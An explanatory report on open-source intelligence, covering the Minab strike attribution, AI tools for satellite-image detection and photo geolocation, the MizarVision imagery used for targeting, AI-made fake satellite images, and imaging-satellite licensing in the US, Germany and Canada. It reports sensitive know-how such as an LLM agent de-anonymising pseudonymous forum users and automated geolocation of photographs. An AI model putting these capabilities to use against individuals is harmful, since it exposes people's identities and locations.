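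So the public evidence never included a picture of an identified weapon hitting the school. It still pointed strongly to the United States, which was attacking the base next door that day with weapons only it had. As Stewart and Ali (2026) recall in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found that American forces were likely responsible. This confirmation is weaker than in the MH17 case because it comes from unnamed officials describing a preliminary finding. According to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, the government had still not accepted responsibility by mid-October, and Pentagon officials planned to hold back the full report until after the midterm elections.

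### Mistakes by outsiders and professionals

Some false attributions come from people who skip the method. Hours after the Minab strike, accounts that support Iran's exiled royal family posted a photograph of what they called a failed Iranian missile launch from the base. The picture showed snow-capped mountains, which Minab does not have, and other users soon traced it to Zanjan, about 800 miles away. Corrections don't always come in time to prevent harm. In 2013, Reddit users hunting for the Boston Marathon bombers wrongly accused a missing student while his family was searching for him.

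More careful analysts have also gone wrong, often by drawing conclusions their pictures couldn't support. In 2011 a Georgetown University team studying China's missile tunnels suggested that the country might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most outside experts put the number at about 240. The tunnels were real, but their length was almost no guide to the number of warheads, and a critic traced the figure of 3,000 to an internet post from 1995. After the Minab strike, Al Jazeera (2026) located videos by matching landmarks but also concluded that the attackers had probably hit the school on purpose. American officials blamed human error, according to The New York Times (2026). Those officials had an obvious interest in saying so, but a satellite picture can't show what the people choosing the targets believed.

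In 2015, Bellingcat argued that Russia's defence ministry had doctored satellite pictures connected with MH17. It mistakenly based part of its case on error level analysis, which compares how heavily different parts of an image have been compressed. Forensic specialists objected that the technique could not show what Bellingcat claimed. Bellingcat's other argument, that vegetation in the pictures did not match images from the stated dates, was stronger.

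Professional analysts make similar mistakes. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American analysts mistook ordinary tanker trucks for signs of chemical weapons. They also thought activity at suspect sites was increasing, partly because satellites had started photographing those sites more often.

Nobody can easily measure how often outside analysts are wrong about weapons, because the true answers are usually secret. Crater counting offers a rough comparison. For *The variability of crater identification among expert and community crater analysts* (2014), Robbins, Antonenko, Kirchoff and colleagues had eight professionals mark craters in the same pictures of the Moon. Their counts differed by up to about 45 per cent either way, depending on the terrain and the size of the craters. The researchers recommended using the consensus of many people marking the same area. Independent geolocation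 works on the same principle, but it helps only if the analysts don't copy one another or all start from the same misleading video.

### What governments still have to themselves

Intercepted communications are the clearest case. Euronews (2022) called phone intercepts a key part of the evidence against the MH17 defendants. Investigators could use photographs to trace the launcher to a field and a brigade, but not to learn what the men who requested and moved it had said to each other. In 2020 Bellingcat and its partners came closer, using phone and travel records bought from Russian data sellers to identify Russian security officers who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Those records did not contain the conversations themselves. Buying leaked data may also be unlawful, and it counts as open-source intelligence only under a broad definition.

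Governments also have agents, internal records and sensors with no commercial equivalent. American officials said within days of the MH17 crash that they had detected the missile launch, but the United States has never published the data. Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces were responsible for the Minab strike, according to the Bloomberg investigation that DeCamp cites, while outsiders needed about a week to build a strong public case. An official also told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the information had not spread widely enough within the military. Outside investigators could not have learned of the analyst's finding from satellite images, although the school's brightly painted walls had been visible on Google Earth for about eight years.

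### Reliance on a few image sellers

The three investigations depended on commercial imagery to different degrees. The MH17 researchers worked mainly from photographs and videos that local people had posted, with Google Earth as a reference. The silo researchers could not have done their work without satellite companies. In Minab, investigators used satellite pictures to establish the damage and the site's history, and videos and fragments to identify the missile.

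Satellite companies depend far more on governments than on journalists. Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than 50 per cent in 2025, and Vantor has contracts with relatively few news organisations. When American sellers restricted pictures of the Middle East in 2026, reporters turned to Copernicus and to foreign suppliers such as Airbus, which charges a few hundred dollars for a single image. These kept many investigations going, but none matched Planet's combination of daily coverage and fairly sharp pictures. Carlos Gonzales, Bellingcat's head of research, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that delays mainly leave his team less certain early on. The investigator Benjamin Strick told Columbia Journalism Review that independent pictures matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the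 facts are still in dispute.

Bill Greer, a former project manager at the company that is now Vantor, wants to reduce this dependence with a non-profit satellite for journalists and aid groups. Common Space, the organisation he co-founded, still has to raise the money and find a country outside American control to license the satellite. Emily Tripp, who directs Airwars, worries that people in power are starting to require expensive satellite images before they believe a report of civilian harm. Witnesses may then struggle to be heard if no satellite company has photographed their village.

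## How AI automates imagery analysis and geolocation

Planet's daily coverage produced more pictures than people could look at. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. At 3 metres per pixel, one complete set contains about 17 trillion pixels, enough to fill two million 4K screens. Looking at each screen for ten seconds would take nearly 700 analysts eight hours every day. At 30 centimetres per pixel, it would take a hundred times as many analysts.

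Analysts have always had to choose where to look, as Decker Eveleth did when he searched for Chinese missile silos. Pictures of everywhere else went unexamined, however cheap they were. With software, examining another square kilometre takes a little computing time and none of an analyst's attention. But people still have to check what the software finds, which can be a lot of work.

### From image to alert

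Most models can't process a whole satellite scene at full resolution, and shrinking it to fit would erase small objects such as lorries. Software therefore starts by cutting the scene into tiles. The tiles overlap, so an object cut off at the edge of one appears whole in the next.

A detection model then processes each tile and produces a box, a label and a confidence score for each object it finds. Developers train the model on images in which people have drawn boxes round aircraft, ships or vehicles. Training takes many labelled examples, which are hard to get for rare weapons. Developers can now start from a *foundation model*, a large model that has learned general visual patterns from huge numbers of images, and adapt it with far fewer examples. Some foundation models are *vision-language models*, which take a picture and a written question and produce a written answer. A user can type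 a request to find round white domes without training the model further.

Change detection compares pictures of the same place from different dates. The software first has to line them up, because a shift of two pixels would make every building seem to have moved. It also has to ignore changes caused by the seasons, the sun's angle or ploughing. Changing sunlight doesn't affect radar images.

Finally, an analyst looks at the alerts and throws out the false ones.

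### Why rare targets cause so many false alarms

Two measures describe how well a detector works. *Recall* is the share of real targets that it finds, and *precision* is the share of its alerts that are correct:

recall = real targets found ÷ all real targets

precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

Suppose an analyst is searching 16,000 square kilometres of desert for missile launchers. Software cuts the images into 400,000 tiles, each 200 metres across, and 20 of them contain a launcher. The detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the empty tiles. The table compares this search with one for aircraft at a known air base, using a detector with the same error rates.

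| | Desert | Air base |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 400,000 | 400 |
| Tiles with a target | 20 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 18 | 90 |
| False alarms | about 4,000 | 3 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 0.4% | 97% |

In the desert, more than 99 per cent of the alerts are false because there are so many empty tiles. The detector is still useful because, at a minute per tile, checking the alerts takes 67 hours, while checking every tile would take about 6,700. The analyst could also accept only high-confidence alerts. If that cut false alarms to 40 and recall to 60 per cent, precision would rise to 23 per cent, but the analyst would miss eight launchers.

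Automation works best for people who already know roughly where to look. Watching a few dozen known air bases is much easier than finding mobile launchers in a large country.

### Locating photographs taken on the ground

General AI models can also do some of the searching that volunteers do by hand to work out where a photograph was taken. In August 2025 Bellingcat tried 24 models on its staff's holiday photographs. Google's AI Mode did best and was the only one to recognise the Dutch seaside town of Noordwijk from a hotel and a Ferris wheel, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse than the model it replaced.

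Later tests are larger and include human experts. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in an offline copy of Google Street View, where they could turn, zoom and move along the road. Some of the scenes came from the world championships of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a Street View scene is. Over 42 championship rounds, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, which corresponds to an error of about 207 kilometres. The better of the two finalists averaged 4,770, which corresponds to about 70 kilometres. The conditions differed, since the players had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map.

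Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher when the researchers stopped it from moving, reaching 4,646, so it could evidently infer a lot from the roads, plants and buildings in a single view. Models did worse when they had to explore, and the best of them found, read or counted a nearby object correctly only 35 per cent of the time. When asked to name the place, the five strongest models got the country right in more than 80 per cent of cases but the street in fewer than half.

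Such scores go out of date quickly. On the championship rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 3,024 points and its successor, Opus 4.7, averaged 4,306. The newest models probably score higher than any of these figures.

Street View scenes are easier to locate in one respect, because the viewer can look in every direction. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used 525 ordinary outdoor photographs and excluded any with famous landmarks or obvious location clues. Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model, placed 26 per cent of them within a kilometre and 58 per cent within 25 kilometres, for about 17 cents per photograph. Most of the photographs came from public collections that may have been in the model's training data, so the results could somewhat overstate its ability.

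A guess within a kilometre gives an investigator a good lead, but a finding needs evidence that others can check. Models are weaker at providing that evidence than at guessing locations. For *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), three expert GeoGuessr players wrote down the clues they used to locate 500 scenes. The best model named the right country 91 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the reigning world champion. The researchers also scored how closely each explanation matched an expert's, using a measure that combines precision and recall. Experts averaged 57 out of 100 against one another, and the best model scored 44. Models often chose a country first and then listed clues to justify it, some of which weren't in the picture.

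Models are also poor at checking claimed locations, which is how many investigations begin. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested five models on street photographs from 30 cities, asking whether each had been taken within 150 metres of a named place. None could tell true claims from false ones as well as an unbiased judge who is right about 69 per cent of the time. In 84 per cent of the cases where the models accepted a false claim, they reported confidence of at least 80 per cent. A chatbot's confirmation of a location, even a confident one, may therefore be worthless to an investigator.

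### Reading images from above

General models do much worse on large overhead images, at least when they have to find something small. *UHR-Micro* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 11,072 questions about 1,212 such images. A typical target measured about 50 by 30 pixels in a picture 4,800 pixels wide. On tasks that involved locating targets, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4 points out of 100 and GPT-5.5 about 1. But Gemini averaged 92 on multiple-choice questions about how objects were arranged.

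The main difficulty is finding the object. One small open model scored 16 on simple location tasks when it received the whole image, but 48 when the researchers cropped the image around the target. When they then had the model inspect up to a dozen close-ups chosen to suit the question, its overall score rose from 27 to 36, higher than any larger model tested. Splitting up the image therefore still matters, even with a general model.

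AI models are also weak at counting objects, which matters for tasks such as estimating how many aircraft are at a base. In *RRS-10K* (2026), a test on unusual overhead scenes, the top score was 87 per cent for recognising whether an object was present, but 64 per cent for counting objects.

### Agents that carry out a whole investigation

An *agent* is a model that can use tools and carry out a task over many steps. In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026), Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues, most of them at Google, measured how much the tools matter. They collected 101 open-ended problems in areas such as disaster response and public health, and kept 76 for testing. Three experts independently wrote down how they would solve each problem, and an automated grader compared the agent's work with the experts' consensus.

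Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 3 out of 100 with only web search, maps and the ability to run code. Adding Google's specialist tools and data, including satellite archives and flood forecasts, raised the score to 52, and instructions to plan ahead and handle dead ends raised it to 63. Google was testing its own product, and the grader judged whether the analysis was sound, not whether its conclusions proved true. Still, most of the gain came from tools and data that Google could refuse to supply, even to someone with an equally good model.

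Agents need less special equipment for text-based investigations. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent internet access and asked it to identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts on the technology forum Hacker News. The agent identified them with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours. Some text tasks don't need a leading company's model. A review, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), reports that GPT4All, which anyone can download and run, sorted open-source material nearly as well as a proprietary model. On photographs, by contrast, Talreja and colleagues found that the explanations given by small downloadable models were little better than those from a model that knew the answer but had never seen the picture.

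### MizarVision

In February 2026, as American forces gathered near Iran, a Chinese company called MizarVision began posting satellite pictures of them with the aircraft and ships labelled. The Hangzhou company was founded in 2021 and has fewer than 200 employees, according to New Space Economy. It made its first post on X four days before the war began. Its pictures showed two American aircraft carrier groups and the numbers and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, the Daily Herald reported.

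The software detects military equipment in pictures and adds labels and coordinates, which makes the pictures searchable. Analysts cited by Bizz Buzz say the software can distinguish between two American refuelling aircraft, the KC-135 and the KC-46. The company also combined pictures with other open sources. According to FlightGlobal, the company used a flight-tracking service to follow an American patrol aircraft from Bahrain to the part of the Arabian Sea where the carrier Abraham Lincoln was operating, and suggested that the aircraft was protecting the ship.

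These examples don't show how good the software is. Its precision and recall are unknown, as is how much people checked the pictures before the company posted them. Large aircraft parked at known bases are among the easiest targets, as the air base example above suggests, and a company can leave out any picture that its software gets wrong. Some of the most striking finds also needed no AI. A picture of Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia showed about a fifth of America's E-3 surveillance aircraft, which are easy to recognise by the large disc on top.

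Accounts of where the pictures came from also conflict. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says MizarVision uses a mix of Western and Chinese data, and both Bizz Buzz and New Space Economy say it has no satellites. But FlightGlobal refers to "MizarVision's satellites", and an analyst quoted in IntelliNews' *China's high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance* called the Prince Sultan picture a Chinese commercial photograph. The company most likely obtained pictures from several suppliers, but public evidence doesn't establish which supplier took each one.

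MizarVision isn't part of China's military but holds a certificate that firms need to supply it. American defence intelligence concluded that Iranian forces had used MizarVision's pictures for targeting, according to an ABC News report cited in Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases*. But an article in To Vima said it was unclear whether or how Iran was using Chinese imagery. The United States imposed sanctions on the company in May.

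### Fake satellite images

People tend to trust satellite pictures because few organisations can take them and, until recently, they were hard to fake. AI image generators have made them much easier to fake. Early in the Iran war, Iranian media carried a picture of a wrecked American base in Bahrain. Someone had apparently used Google's AI to add the damage to a Google Earth image, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). Genuine pictures later showed that the base had been damaged, but not as the fake showed.

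On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth. Users could zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there. Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, asked for a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, among other things, and the tool refused none of his requests. NPR's reporters made pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol under water. Investigators objected that Google was putting a tool for making fakes inside the one they used to detect them. Google withdrew the generator the next day, saying that people had shared images that appeared to break its rules and that it would work on stronger safeguards.

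Google pointed out that every generated image carried SynthID, a watermark that its other products can detect. The watermark is good evidence that a picture is artificial, but a picture without it may still be artificial, because other companies' generators don't have to add one.

Investigators have better ways to test a suspicious picture. They can ask who took it and look for the original in the supplier's archive. They can compare it with older pictures, since a fake made from an archive image may repeat the same parked cars and shadows. They can also check whether the shadows fit the stated date and time. Zhang and Wang cite a 2018 study that used the shadow check on ordinary photographs and caught 91.5 per cent of those with false times or places.

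The most convincing check is a picture of the same place from a different satellite. Even a low-resolution one can show whether a large building is still standing, and a forger can't alter another operator's archive. Evan Hill was one of the Washington Post reporters who checked Iran's pictures of American bases this way. He told Columbia Journalism Review that with Planet's more recent images, his team could have been fully confident that Iran's pictures were genuine.

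## Licensing of private imaging satellites

Governments have mostly tried to control satellite imagery by regulating the satellites' operators, because relatively few companies operate them. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also requires each state to authorise and supervise what its companies do in space. In the United States, a company needs an imaging licence to operate a satellite that takes pictures, but not to write software that finds warships in them.

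Congress gave the job of licensing private imaging satellites to the Secretary of Commerce, who delegated it to NOAA. Around the start of 2024, NOAA's licensing office had four staff to oversee 78 licensees and 1,386 licensed satellites, according to Payload's *The Future of CRSRA With Its New Director*.

### Who needs a licence

The current rules are in Part 960 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020). They define the operator as whoever has the final say over what the instrument photographs. American citizens, permanent residents and companies need a licence wherever they operate, and foreigners need one if they operate from the United States. A company that only runs a ground station for someone else's satellite does not need one. Universities need licences too, and in 2024 they made up 28 per cent of licensees.

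The licensing rules used to cover more than imaging satellites. In March 2018, SpaceX cut short a live broadcast of a launch because filming from its rocket counted as photographing the Earth from orbit. The 2020 rules exempt cameras with a mainly technical purpose, such as checking that a satellite has separated from its rocket.

### The laws and directives

The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 kept the licensing clause of the 1984 Landsat Act but no longer required private operators to sell to everyone on the same terms. It gave the government 120 days to decide on a license application. Licensees had to protect national security and offer any government the pictures they had taken of its territory, a principle the UN General Assembly had adopted in 1986.

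Companies soon applied to sell one-metre pictures, sharp enough for military use. President Clinton responded in March 1994 with a directive, PDD-23. It promised favourable consideration to systems whose capabilities were "available or are planned for availability in the world marketplace" (Vedda, 2017, *Updating National Policy on Commercial Remote Sensing*). Foreign availability became an official reason to approve a satellite. A strict reading of the directive would have kept American firms from ever leading the market, but officials licensed optical satellites better than any foreign competitor's.

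President Bush's 2003 policy, NSPD-27, made that lead an explicit goal. It encouraged companies to build satellites superior to any foreign commercial system, but let the government reserve the sharpest images and the fastest delivery for itself and for buyers it approved. A company could therefore be allowed to build a satellite but not to sell its sharpest images to most customers.

### Complaints about the old rules

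Until 2020, officials from several departments agreed on licence conditions in private. Applicants waited up to 120 days, or longer if the government wanted more time, and learned the conditions only when the licence arrived. The conditions were permanent, and the government could add more later. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), which explains the new rules, acknowledges that long delays had been common for new kinds of sensor.

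NOAA also thought the old approach had stopped working. It had issued only about 25 licences by 2006, when it counted roughly 29 foreign systems. Over the next 14 years, it issued well over 100 more, while foreign operators launched or planned more than 250 systems. If NOAA relaxed a limit only after foreign companies had passed it, American companies could at best match them.

In 2019, the Commerce Department proposed sorting satellites by the risk they posed to national security. Companies objected that nearly every commercial system would count as high-risk, and many warned that the rule could set the industry back. The department then adopted a suggestion from its advisory committee and several companies to sort satellites by whether anyone else already sold comparable images. A satellite could pose a security risk and still get a licence with few restrictions, because restricting it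 would achieve little if a foreign company sold the same images.

### The three tiers

The rules took effect on 20 July 2020. NOAA puts each system into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Who already supplies comparable images | Licence conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A supplier that needs no American licence | Nine standard conditions |
| 2 | American licensees only | The standard conditions, a duty to obey orders to stop imaging, and limits on photographing other spacecraft |
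| 3 | Nobody | All the Tier 2 conditions, plus any temporary ones |

The standard conditions are mostly administrative. Licensees must report malfunctions, confirm each year that their details are correct, and admit inspectors at 48 hours' notice. They must also observe a limit on the resolution of images of Israel. Before taking a detailed picture of someone else's satellite, a Tier 2 or Tier 3 licensee must get the owner's written consent and give NOAA five days' notice.

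Two definitions decide most cases. Images are *available* if someone other than a government can readily and consistently obtain them. Free images from Europe's Sentinel satellites count, but images that only a foreign air force can get don't. Images are *substantially the same* if a customer could use one product in place of the other. To judge this, NOAA considers resolution, revisit rate, the parts of the spectrum recorded, and any limits that foreign governments put on sales. A sharp German image that most customers can't buy may therefore not count as a substitute.

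According to *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2021), NOAA identifies the best foreign products through open-source research. It has promised to update its thresholds at least quarterly. Applicants can also submit their own evidence, which gives American companies an incentive to tell the government how good their foreign competitors are.

NOAA must license any applicant it expects to obey the rules, and it can't refuse one because the satellite is too capable or too risky. The security agencies influence licensing through the conditions attached to each licence, especially the temporary ones in Tier 3.

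When NOAA puts a system in Tier 3, the Secretaries of Defense and State have 21 days to propose temporary conditions. The Commerce Department must consider whether the risk is specific and compelling, whether the condition would work, and whether the government could address the risk less restrictively. But it must accept the other departments' findings on these points unless it takes the dispute to more senior officials. Defense and State therefore largely judge their own proposals, and the main check on them is a time limit.

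A temporary condition can last for one year, normally counted from the day the company first delivers images that officials can use to evaluate the system. The Commerce Department can extend it twice, by up to a year each time. After three years, only a personal request from the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can prolong it. NOAA expected the government to use this time to protect itself, for example by changing its operations, before foreign companies developed the same technology.

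### A radar satellite goes through the test

Suppose a Colorado company applies on 1 March 2027 to operate a radar satellite with a resolution of 15 centimetres, when the sharpest radar images on sale anywhere have a resolution of 25 centimetres. The company plans to sell only 50-centimetre images, to insurers.

1. By 8 March, NOAA confirms that the application is complete.
2. By 15 March, it chooses a tier. The sales plan makes no difference, because NOAA judges what a satellite can do. It decides that 25-centimetre images are no substitute for 15-centimetre ones and puts the system in Tier 3.
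3. By 5 April, the Defense Department asks for a condition that only the US government may buy images sharper than 25 centimetres.
4. By 7 May, NOAA issues the licence with that condition.
5. The satellite reaches orbit in January 2028, and the company delivers its first test images on 1 April. The condition ends on 1 April 2029, or on 1 April 2031 if the Commerce Department extends it twice.

A competitor can end the temporary condition sooner. If a Japanese company starts selling comparable images in June 2029, NOAA can move the Colorado satellite to Tier 1. Its operator can then sell its sharpest images freely and no longer has to obey orders to stop imaging. If the competitor is American, the satellite moves to Tier 2, where the temporary condition ends but the operator must still obey such orders.

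NOAA can't reverse these moves. If the Japanese company went bankrupt a year later, the Colorado satellite would stay in Tier 1, even though the US government could once again control the only supplier. The satellite could return to a stricter tier only if its owner asked to change the licence, for example to add a better sensor.

### Results since 2020

The average time to issue a licence fell from 48 days in 2020 to 14 in 2023, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023). In 2024 the office issued 11 new licences, ten of them within the 60 days that the new rules allow. But the 60 days start only when the office accepts an application as complete. Companies complained that the consultation before that point was opaque and unpredictable in length, so the official figures may understate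 the wait.

The first temporary conditions reached their three-year limit on 19 July 2023, and NOAA removed 39 of them. It lifted all the temporary conditions on X-band radar, the type that many small radar satellites use, and some on photographing other spacecraft and quickly revisiting the same place. For certain kinds of imaging, it reduced the off-limits area to less than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface. The Secretary of Defense asked to keep a few conditions and must justify them again each year.

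Twenty-three companies had Tier 3 licences in early 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing* (2023). That was roughly 30 per cent of all licensees, a large share for a tier meant for images that nobody else sold. Payload reported that NOAA cut 69 conditions from 11 licences in 2023, so at least a dozen of the 23 companies had no condition lifted that year. Outsiders can't tell whether these companies had no conditions or had conditions that stayed in force, because NOAA did not publish a detailed list of the conditions it lifted.

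Congress has tried to get more information about licensing. The legal requirement for an annual report lapsed in 2020. In March 2025 the House passed a bill to restore the report until 2030 (*Commercial Remote Sensing Amendment Act of 2025*, Congressional Record, 2025). The report would list every application and licence by tier and give the reason for each choice of tier. The House had passed similar bills in the two previous Congresses, but they did not become law.

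The tiers were still in the regulations, unchanged, in August 2026. In March of that year, the Office of Space Commerce proposed a single process to coordinate the different permissions that space companies need. *OSC Releases Updated Mission Authorization Proposal* (2026) states that the imaging regulator would keep its existing legal duties. Later in 2026, Congress separately requested new regulation.

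### Germany checks each order

Germany needed a law because TerraSAR-X, its first commercial radar satellite, was about to produce images with military value. The Satellite Data Security Act took effect in December 2007, a few months after the launch. It applies to satellites that exceed a technical threshold and requires both the operator and the company that sells the images to get government approval.

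The seller must then check every order for sensitivity, using criteria that the government has set. These include:

- how much detail the image will show, given the sensor's settings and the processing;
- which area it covers;
- how soon after collection the customer will receive it;
- who the customer is and where the data will go.

A German seller of satellite images considers together how detailed and how recent an image is, what area it shows, how quickly it will be delivered, and who is buying it. If the order falls below the sensitivity threshold, the seller can deliver the image without contacting the government. Otherwise it needs a permit from the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA). A year-old image of farmland would normally pass. BAFA would want to examine an order for a detailed image of an area where German soldiers are deployed, to be delivered within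 hours to an unfamiliar customer.

The German system is a form of managed access in which the company does most of the screening. The government can stop a particular sale without restricting others. American imaging licences contain nothing similar. In an example from NOAA, a licensee sells images to a foreign government through a cloud service and doesn't need the agency's approval for the contract, although sanctions and other laws still apply. The German system depends on the seller knowing its customers and applying the criteria honestly, and an approved customer may still pass an image on.

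### Canada controls the whole system

Canada passed its Remote Sensing Space Systems Act in November 2005 and brought it into force in April 2007. The United States had pressed for controls because Canada's planned RADARSAT-2 satellite would produce much sharper radar images for sale than its predecessor. The two governments signed an agreement in 2000 that Canada would adopt controls on its commercial satellites comparable to American ones. Similar controls among allies make it harder for a customer refused in one country to buy images from another.

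The Canadian law covers more activities than the American one. It has no resolution threshold, and it applies to receiving raw satellite data as well as to commanding the satellite. The foreign minister issues the licences, considering national security, defence and Canada's international obligations. A licence can limit who receives raw data and which image products the company may supply to whom. The government can also interrupt service or demand priority for its own orders.

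A foreign company can need federal permission just to operate an antenna in Canada. Planet and the Norwegian company KSAT ran into this at Inuvik, an Arctic town well placed to receive data from satellites that pass near the pole. Private dishes went up there in 2016, and the companies waited roughly two years for approval to use them. The delay held up ground stations that the companies could have built in Alaska or Norway instead. Since 2020, American rules haven't required a separate licence for such a station.

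### Whether strict licences moved business abroad

The industry argues that when a government restricts its own companies, customers buy comparable images from foreign ones. SatNews (2026) still described this as the regulators' central problem. NOAA wrote in 2020 that some operators had arguably set up abroad because American rules were too strict, but it named none of them.

Radar provides the clearest evidence that licence conditions kept products off the market. Vedda wrote in 2017 that domestic regulation had so far been an insurmountable barrier for American companies that wanted to sell radar images. Umbra, which entered the market later, had a satellite that could take 16-centimetre images, but the company could not sell them to the public until NOAA lifted the radar conditions in 2023. Its chief operating officer told Breaking Defense that the old limits had slowed the company's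 growth and forced it to keep restricted data separate. Umbra had an interest in saying so, but it already had the product and announced the sharper images on the day NOAA announced the change.

Licensing is a less certain explanation for the long American absence from commercial radar imaging. Germany's TerraSAR-X reached the market years before American radar satellites, even though the law required its sellers to check every order. Its public funding may therefore have mattered more than lenient regulation.

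Some of the usual examples concern export controls rather than imaging licences. Export controls cover the sale of hardware and know-how, while an imaging licence covers the operation of a satellite, so a government could relax one and keep the other. RADARSAT-2 was going to use an American-built spacecraft body, but delays over export permits led the Canadians to choose an Italian supplier. Vedda likewise blames strict export controls on satellite technology for prompting other countries to invest in their own.

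The number of licensees doesn't show what effect the 2020 rules had either. The industry was already growing quickly under the stricter rules in force before 2020, from about 25 licences issued by 2006 to more than 150 by 2020. The Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024) reports that the number of companies with licences rose from 42 to 54 between 2020 and 2024, but the number of new licences issued each year fell. The briefing lists the effects of the 2020 rules on industry and on national security as open questions.

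### The security agencies' case

The Defense Department worried that sharp radar images would reveal secrets about military bases, and that pictures of objects in orbit would expose secret satellites, some of which may be disguised as debris. NOAA accepts that restrictions largely protected such secrets at first, because American companies were often the only source of the images. The same reasoning supports the temporary conditions, which apply only while nobody else sells the product.

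It is hard to judge from outside how much protection the temporary conditions gave, because neither the conditions nor any precautions the Defense Department took are public. By 2023 the department had not made a convincing case for keeping most of the conditions. It may have used the three years to adapt, as NOAA intended, or the conditions may never have been necessary.

Looser licences can also serve security. The US government can inspect an American operator or order it to stop imaging, but it has no such power over a company that has moved to Finland. NOAA therefore wants the United States to be the "flag of choice" for the most capable satellites. Its licensing office once aimed to have as many systems as possible in Tier 2, where only American companies sell the images and an order to stop can still work.

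Since Ikonos, however, foreign suppliers have taken seven to ten years to match American advances in optical resolution. If they keep taking that long to match American advances, the three-year limit will normally end temporary conditions years before foreign competition makes them useless. NOAA accepted this because it feared that longer restrictions would encourage foreign companies to catch up sooner.

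## Limits on image resolution

Customers noticed the limit on resolution more than any other licence condition. Officials could state it as a single number, and a company could comply by blurring its pictures before selling them, while still giving the originals to the government. A limit on resolution doesn't reveal which places are sensitive, as a ban on photographing particular places would. It also leaves map-makers and farmers with a usable product. Its weakness is that it restricts pictures of harmless places, such as wheat fields, as much as pictures of air bases.

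### What more pixels show

A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 8.1 square metres. Dividing that by the area of one pixel gives the number of pixels on the car.

| Ground sample distance | Pixels on a car | Role in American rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2 | Limit for images of Israel, 1998 to 2020 |
| 1 m | 8 | Limit for radar images from 2009 |
| 0.5 m | 32 | General limit for optical images until 2014 |
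| 0.4 m | 51 | Limit for images of Israel from 2020 |
| 0.3 m | 90 | None, but about the sharpest optical images now on sale |
| 0.25 m | 130 | General limit for optical images from 2014 |

At a resolution of 2 metres, a car is a blur that could be mistaken for a shed. At half a metre, its outline is recognisable. At 25 centimetres, an analyst can pick out the windscreen and tell which way the car is pointing, according to Robert Zitz, an executive at the defence contractor Leidos, in Trajectory's *Dark Skies, Bright Future* (2015).

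Intelligence analysts grade images by what they can make out in them. The American scale, the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale, runs from 0 to 9. At level 4 an analyst can identify large fighter aircraft by type, at level 6 the spare tyre on a medium-sized lorry, and at level 9 a vehicle's registration number. Halving the ground sample distance raises the rating by about one level if the light, haze and contrast stay the same. The 2-metre images that were the best buyers could get of Israel were therefore about two levels below the half-metre images on sale for Jordan.

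### Why sharp images cost so much

Light spreads out slightly when it enters a telescope, so each point on the ground becomes a small blur in the picture. A wider mirror makes the blur smaller. The smallest detail that a satellite can separate is roughly:

smallest detail = 1.22 × wavelength × altitude ÷ mirror width

WorldView-3 has a mirror 1.1 metres wide and orbits at 617 kilometres. Green light has a wavelength of about 0.55 millionths of a metre, so the smallest detail the satellite can resolve in green light is 1.22 × 0.00000055 × 617,000 ÷ 1.1 = 0.38 metres. Two lamps on the ground 38 centimetres apart would barely be distinguishable from each other.

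eoPortal's *WorldView-3* lists the satellite's advertised pixel size as 31 centimetres, which is how finely the detector samples the 38-centimetre blur from the mirror. Designers keep the two figures close because much wider pixels would lose detail the mirror can resolve, while much narrower ones would mostly divide the same blur into smaller squares. A 31-centimetre object therefore won't necessarily stand out in a 31-centimetre image.

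An operator can get a sharper picture by flying a satellite lower. South Korea's Kompsat-3 and Kompsat-3A carry the same camera. *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine* (Zerbini and Fradley) reports that Kompsat-3 has 0.7-metre pixels from 675 kilometres up and Kompsat-3A has 0.55-metre pixels from 528 kilometres, as the geometry predicts. But a lower satellite meets more air, so it needs more fuel to stay in orbit.

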